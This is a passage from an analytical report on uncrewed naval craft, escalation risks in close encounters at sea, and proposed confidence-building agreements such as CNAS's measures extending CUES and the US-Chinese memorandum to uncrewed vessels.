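| Navies do not want to risk expensive ships | No, because owners buy many of these craft to be expendable |

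### The temptation to shoot first

Missiles are the main reason to doubt that the sea will always have this calming effect. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and analyst, described a missile exchange with a simple formula:

ships lost = (missiles fired at the group − missiles it shoots down) / hits needed to disable one ship

Suppose two groups of three ships meet. Each ship can fire four missiles and shoot down two, and two hits disable it. If one group fires first, the other stops six of the 12 missiles, and the remaining six disable all three of its ships before they can fire back. If both groups fire at once, both lose all their ships. But if each ship can shoot down four missiles, none get through and firing first brings no advantage. The Sea Control podcast episode *The Best Defense is a Good Offense with ENS Kara Dowling* builds on Hughes's work to examine attack as a way for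 a ship to defend itself.

Caverley and Dombrowski argue that the usual view of maritime Asia as a stable, defensive standoff leaves out this temptation to strike first, along with naval culture and bureaucratic incentives. Reviewing their work in *Why Do We Need to Study Naval Power*, Patalano (2021) is convinced that this culture and these incentives keep the US Navy committed to an offensive posture even as technology favours defence, but considers it an open question whether that posture makes escalation more likely. Patalano notes that their Cold War examples, such as the naval standoff during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, were part of crises on land, and cites Bowers's point that none of the Korean sea battles led to open war.

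The US-Chinese rivalry has no land front like the one that divided Europe. Bowers concedes that this could weaken the fear of a devastating war and give commanders more freedom to escalate. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, see a greater risk of limited conventional war in East Asian waters today than of fighting on land in Europe during the Cold War. The paradox in their title is that states may feel safer fighting a small war when nuclear weapons make all-out war seem unthinkable.

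Uncrewed craft could either weaken or strengthen the temptation to strike first. Spreading missiles across many small vessels makes it harder to destroy them all in one salvo, which reduces the gain from striking first. But a fleet may depend on a surveillance drone to aim its missiles. If a rival shoots that drone down during a crisis, the fleet's commander may conclude that an attack is about to begin. By contrast, the Predator in Lin-Greenberg's games was a cheap machine on a routine flight, and its loss did not leave a fleet unable to aim its missiles.

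An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) that follows a submarine carrying nuclear missiles threatens the weapons that the submarine's country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz warns that if governments thought such tracking worked, they might feel pressure to strike before losing those weapons. He doubts that it will work soon, because UUVs have little power and communicate poorly underwater. Even so, a submarine captain who discovers a UUV close behind may treat it as a serious threat.

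### Does unclear law make matters worse?

Baker argues that unclear law makes escalation harder to predict. States disagree about what conduct is acceptable at sea in peacetime and how to punish unacceptable conduct. Uncrewed craft widen this disagreement, so a state that uses or harasses one can easily misjudge how far it can go.

This is plausible, but Baker offers it as a hypothesis and says that escalation also depends on domestic politics and on relations between the two states. The peacetime seizures of American craft in 2016 and 2022 do not strongly support it, because the law was unclear both times and nobody fired a shot. The ambiguity may even have helped, because China and Iran could say they had removed a hazard and then return the craft without admitting a violation.

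Uncertainty about facts can also slow escalation. Investigators took almost two months to attribute the *Cheonan*'s sinking to a North Korean torpedo, and Bowers thinks the delay made it harder for South Korea to justify an immediate military response. Baker's argument is strongest where the facts are clear but the limits are not, for example if a coastal state openly disables a USV that its owner regards as a warship.

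### Six paths from encounter to crisis

Misidentification has the longest history. In 1904, during Russia's war with Japan, a Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. The British public was furious, but establishing the facts took long enough for both governments to calm down. The dispute ended with an apology and an international inquiry. Automation can cause the same kind of error. Horowitz attributes friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot missiles in 2003 to false confidence in the system's identification of aircraft. In 2024, a German frigate mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone. All these cases happened during wars. A force can reduce the danger by requiring a second, independent identification before it fires, and a craft's owner can help by marking the craft and telling nearby forces where it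 is.

A malfunction could also look like an attack. When a drone boat suddenly accelerated in the US Navy's 2025 trials, the people there knew it was their own, but a foreign crew might have thought it was attacking. No rival navy seems to have made that mistake with a USV in peacetime. The remedy is for the craft to signal that it is out of control and for its owner to call the other side's headquarters within minutes. Horowitz warns that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident. The other side can easily see a jammed rudder, but may have to take the owner's word for a programming error.

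A craft can also surprise its owner by doing exactly what it was programmed to do. Suppose a navy allows its USVs to hold their course when a foreign patrol boat first challenges them. If a crisis then breaks out on land, the same manoeuvre may look like a deliberate provocation. RAND's wargame makes this plausible, but it remains a hypothesis for encounters at sea. Owners could put an expiry time on such permissions, so that the craft returns to more cautious behaviour unless a commander renews them. This would be especially useful underwater. The Atlantic Council's account of Aquatic Tiger, a wargame about Taiwan, notes that long-range underwater vehicles have limited communications, so their tasks cannot be changed immediately. A government that wants to calm a crisis may be unable to recall them in time.

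A dispute over a drone's location brought Iran and the United States close to fighting in 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone and the United States prepared strikes in response. The owner can lower this risk by keeping its craft well outside the boundary and programming it to turn back before it enters that margin. The margin should be larger than any likely navigation error, including one caused by false satellite signals. But a craft kept farther away collects less intelligence, as happened when the United States rerouted its drones over the Black Sea in 2023. The owner can also publish the craft's track quickly after an incident.

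The restraint in Lin-Greenberg's wargames gives little reason to expect the same if an uncrewed craft kills someone on the other side. The victim's government would have to respond to a death without a captain to blame. No uncrewed craft appears to have killed anyone in a peacetime encounter between rival forces, although the Black Sea collision of 2023 came close. The fatal collision near Hainan in 2001, between two crewed aircraft, caused a diplomatic crisis but no fighting. At sea, the best prevention is to turn away early, as the COLREGs require. After a collision, the uncrewed vessel should stop if it can, send its position and call for rescue. Its owner should offer help and share the recordings before the two governments argue about fault.

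Finally, two automated systems could react to each other. Suppose both sides program their patrol boats to go two knots faster than any foreign boat nearby. If one boat is travelling at 10 knots, the other speeds up to 12, the first speeds up to 14, and so on. If each step takes five seconds, one of them reaches 30 knots in 50 seconds. Each operator sees a foreign boat speeding up for no apparent reason.

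There is no public record of such a spiral between rival navies' craft, and RAND's game is the closest evidence. Still, Breaking Defense reported that a CNAS and Hoover Institution tabletop exercise led to a call for common rules because of the risk of collisions and escalation between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. An owner can break the spiral without the other side's help by limiting how many times its craft may respond to another vessel's movements. After two or three responses, the craft should slow down, keep clear and call its operator. The owner can test this limit in simulation by running the craft against a copy of itself, and then against an opponent that never backs down.

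## Which agreements on uncrewed encounters have been proposed, and could they hold?

The rules in INCSEA, CUES and the US-Chinese memorandum were written for captains and pilots, and only some of them apply to uncrewed craft. Since 2021, researchers, most of them American, have proposed ways to fill the gaps. Nearly all their proposals are confidence-building measures (CBMs), such as notifications, signals and rules of conduct, meant to make an unwanted war less likely. Unlike arms control, most of these measures leave each side free to build whatever craft it wants.

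### The autonomous incidents agreement

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that a program follows its instructions even when events have made them foolish, whereas a crew can follow a broad order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. They also worried that if an autonomous craft fired on a government's forces, that government could not tell whether anyone had meant it to shoot. Software now interprets broad orders far better than it did in 2021, but an outsider still cannot tell who or what decided to fire.

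Besides INCSEA, they took maritime prize law as a model. From the 12th century on, European states developed these wartime rules for warships and privateers (private ships licensed to attack enemy trade), which spent long periods out of their governments' reach. The rules settled in advance which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, and what happened to cargo and crews. A USV without a data link is in a similar position. The agreement that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind would contain:

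- rules of the road for autonomous craft, especially at sea and in the air
- notice of deployments in disputed areas
- a channel for officers to settle questions, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress

States would probably have to write an agreement down so that each knew what to expect, but it would not have to be legally binding.

Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt whoever broke it. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for instance, teaches the enemy to fight to the end. Prize law stopped working this way when submarines arrived, because a submarine had to surface to follow the rules, which exposed it to attack. In the First World War, the incentive to ignore them was too strong. Rules for uncrewed craft can be judged the same way. Having to turn early is only a small disadvantage to a USV's owner, but making a small, hard-to-detect USV announce itself to every warship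 takes away much of its military value, so navies would probably drop that rule first.

A state could also announce rules for its own craft unilaterally. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "shoot-second" policy, under which an armed autonomous craft never fires first but fires back if shot at. They argue that if every navy adopted this policy, it could be stable. That depends on the craft correctly recognising when they are being shot at. If a USV mistakes a signal rocket for gunfire, it will fire back, and an opposing craft following the same policy will treat that as the first shot and return fire.

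Later proposals put more weight on dealing with accidents. Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, called for a framework, including ways to back down, for governments to use when an autonomous system was involved in an accident. Kahn thought the time was right because military AI was becoming useful but was still taking shape. Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026 and described a forum where states would share information about deployed systems that use machine learning. The forum could grow out of the US-Chinese maritime talks. It is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident, but a government might be more willing to believe that explanation if it already knew about the system.

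That is a more modest aim than a full set of rules. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and warns that sharing information could reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more dangerous.

### CNAS's three steps

Most early writing on such measures was abstract, according to *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to work out the details, and another fund added the same amount. In the resulting report, published in March 2024, the retired US submarine officer Thomas Shugart goes through the existing agreements clause by clause. The 2014 US-Chinese memorandum, for example, defines military vessels by reference to the Law of the Sea Convention's article on warships and to CUES, so it seems to exclude uncrewed vessels.

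CNAS recommends three steps, each building on the one before:

1. The United States declares that it will apply CUES and the US-Chinese memorandum, including its 2015 annex on aircraft, to uncrewed craft. Friendly navies make matching declarations about CUES. CNAS suggests nine countries, among them Japan, Australia, Indonesia and Singapore.
2. Washington and Beijing use their maritime talks to agree on small amendments that extend the existing rules to uncrewed vessels and aircraft.
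3. They negotiate a fuller set of measures, including radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed craft and a ban on blinding their navigation sensors.

As Shugart describes the small amendments, both sides would also follow international guidance as far as practicable and wait for it to be revised. Waiting is a weaker plan now than in early 2024, when the International Maritime Organization planned to have a mandatory code for autonomous ships in force by 2028. That code is now due in 2032, and the voluntary version excludes warships, so two navies that waited would still have to write their own rules.

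Either side could suspend these measures at any time, except a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. By contrast, a party to INCSEA must give six months' notice to leave.

### What a rival can check

CNAS argues that rivals who distrust each other should agree only on things each can check, because otherwise each will suspect the other of cheating even when it isn't. Another navy can observe a craft's markings, lights, broadcasts, position and movement, and how it behaves towards other craft from day to day. It can sometimes also see whether the craft carries weapons.

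A force that encounters an uncrewed craft cannot readily find out who or what is steering it, or how it will react to an attack. The force also cannot be sure who owns the craft, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries. Many craft are small, which makes it hard to tell how many are in an area.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre considered marking craft to show how autonomous they were. But they saw that a light indicating autonomy would not prove it in the way that a fighter pilot proves a plane is armed by tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. They warned that a signal others trusted but misunderstood could be more dangerous than no signal.

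Rules should govern conduct rather than software. A rule that no USV may come within 500 yards of a foreign warship applies whether a sailor or a program is steering, and the warship can check compliance by radar. A rule that a person must approve every turn would be impossible to check from outside. With rules on conduct, negotiators also don't have to agree on what "autonomous" means. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kuhn and Williams, 2024) applies the same principle more widely, proposing informal limits on actions that can lead to escalation rather than on capabilities.

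Some of the fuller measures fail CNAS's own test. The measures in the table come from CNAS and Shugart, and most of the assessments are inferences from CNAS's lists.

| Measure | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Radio frequencies on which crews can reach uncrewed craft, as far as feasible | Yes, by calling |
| No blinding of navigation or collision-avoidance sensors, or of control and communication systems | Partly; a camera can record a laser, but it is harder to prove who jammed a link |
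| Uncrewed aircraft fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft | Yes, if the two sides agree on distances |
| A signal that a craft has "gone rogue" | The signal can be heard, but a rival cannot tell whether it is true |
| Areas where uncrewed craft operate only unarmed | Only for weapons carried in plain view |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | No |

The nuclear ban is on the list even though CNAS counts nuclear weapons among the things a rival cannot readily verify. It may still be worth having, because neither country would give up much. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that deployed nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. But an expert CNAS interviewed said the ban might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons. A US-Chinese ban would also not bind Russia, which has announced a nuclear-armed underwater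 vehicle called Poseidon, though Horowitz says experts dispute whether it exists.

### When conduct misleads

CNAS lists position among the things a rival can check, but Iran and the United States never agreed on where the American RQ-4 drone was when Iran shot it down in 2019. Each government could track the drone, but neither could convince the other, or the public, with its own data. A rule about distances should therefore also require both sides to share their tracking data after an incident. Position broadcasts can also mislead. In June 2021, false AIS tracks placed two NATO warships off Sevastopol, which would have looked like a provocation to anyone who couldn't check by radar or other means.

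A craft that follows the rules may still be dangerous. An American Corsair USV can rescue airmen or carry explosives, and on either mission it could follow every rule of the road until the last few minutes. By contrast, the uncrewed vessel that sped up across a ship's bow in the North Atlantic broke any sensible rule of conduct, but its operator may have been trying to get it out of the way. Distinguishing good conduct from bad helps least underwater, where another navy usually cannot see what the craft is doing.

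These cases suggest adding a duty to explain dangerous manoeuvres, but they do not justify rules about software, which would be hard to check. After a dangerous manoeuvre, the owner could tell the other navy whether a person or a program chose it and what has changed since. The other navy would have to trust the explanation, but it could see whether the craft repeated the manoeuvre.

### The South China Sea exercise

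In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran a tabletop exercise for CNAS to try out its proposals. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier strike group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed craft in the area. The participants included current and former US officials, military officers, academics and staff from leading AI companies. The organisers divided them into groups, told each group that a different set of measures had been in place before the crisis, and asked how events might unfold.

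Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to join, or joined and then cheated. But the exercise also suggested that one or both sides might set the measures aside in a full-blown crisis, because uncrewed craft would then serve as what CNAS calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government that wants to go beyond protest without killing anyone can damage or seize a drone, and the other side can respond in kind or let it go. Lin-Greenberg's wargames, in which teams that had lost a drone recommended no strikes, make this plausible.

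The call for unilateral adoption is weak evidence that the measures would work. It is the opinion of experts who came to discuss these proposals, and most of those Founders Pledge lists seem to have been American, so they had to guess how China would react. The finding about crises is more credible because it counts against the organisers' own project.

Shugart doubts that the two countries would agree on permanent areas for unarmed craft, and suggests that one or both could announce such areas when tension rises. But judging by the exercise, that is when the measures are least likely to hold. A government that openly suspended the rules in a crisis would at least be warning the other side, though the other side might take the announcement as a sign that an attack was coming.

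### Objections and replies

CNAS concedes that a code will not stop a state that harasses on purpose. Shugart, like Redden and Saunders, thinks that China deliberately makes encounters seem risky, in which case measures that make them safer work against Chinese policy. He told Breaking Defense by email that the United States would still give up little by going first, since it would probably program its craft to follow the rules anyway. American craft would then not add to the confusion, which could reduce accidents even if other craft behaved recklessly. This is a good argument for adopting the rules, but not a reason to expect less harassment.

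China also has a reason to object to equal protection for drones, which fly a large share of American reconnaissance missions near its coast. A ban on jamming or dazzling them would remove two ways of contesting those flights without killing anyone, leaving China to tolerate the drones, intercept them or shoot them down. Negotiators could limit the ban to interference with systems that prevent collisions. CNAS's wording already covers navigation and collision-avoidance sensors but not surveillance cameras, although one camera may serve both purposes. Its ban on interfering with communications would also protect the link that transmits the intelligence. The agreement could state that it does not settle what foreign forces may do in an EEZ. China might find such terms more acceptable as it sends more of its own UAVs past Japan.

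Horowitz and Scharre mention keeping autonomous craft out of other countries' EEZs altogether, an alternative that would suit China better. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would be giving up a freedom it has long defended. Horowitz and Scharre expect agreement to be hardest in disputed areas, where the danger is greatest.

CNAS reports that China tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe that the United States misused arms control inspections to gain access to Soviet society. China also wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. Rules on conduct largely avoid this dispute because a navy can check compliance with the radar and cameras it already uses, so neither side has to admit inspectors.

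China's preference for multilateral arrangements is harder to reconcile with CNAS's plan. The forum that approved CUES would fit that preference, because China is a member and hosted the 2014 vote. A declaration by the United States and its partners might pressure China, but Shugart admits that it could also make China more suspicious.

The last objection is that a broken rule can do more harm than no rule, because the other side may use the violation to justify escalating. CNAS adds that one breach can lead to others as trust falls. India and China now regularly violate their border agreements, which some Indians consider almost meaningless.

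Uncrewed craft make this objection more serious because they will break rules by accident. Even if only one close encounter in 10,000 leads to a violation, a busy fleet of 30 USVs could commit about two a year. An agreement could allow for this by treating a first violation as a fault that the owner must report and correct, and only a repeated violation as grounds for protest. A government could abuse that leniency by calling a deliberate act a fault, but only once or twice before the pattern became obvious.

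### What governments had done by late 2026

The US-Chinese maritime talks are the obvious place to start, and they already include many of the right people. Air force officers from both countries joined naval officers at the November 2024 session in Qingdao, the South China Morning Post reported. Their attendance matters because CUES may not cover air force drones. A year later in Hawaii, the two sides discussed "typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in May 2026 they again assessed how well both were following the 2014 memorandum.

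The public accounts of these sessions do not mention uncrewed craft, though some of the cases may have involved them. The two sides have an agenda for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), but have not said what is on it. Neither government appears to have proposed the amendments that CNAS wanted, and the United States does not appear to have made the declaration.

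Governments have made more progress on general principles. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, Horowitz notes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Their agreement has a similar aim to CNAS's nuclear measure, but it would still let either country put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed craft as long as a person decides when to use them.

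In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva gave experts two years to draft international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They left open whether the rules will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

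The drafting will probably have little effect on close encounters. It takes place under a convention that restricts certain weapons in armed conflict, while most encounters happen in peacetime and end without a shot. The experts will have to consider systems such as an armed USV that returns fire by itself, as under a shoot-second policy, but their task does not cover a USV that cuts across a destroyer's bow or ignores a hail.
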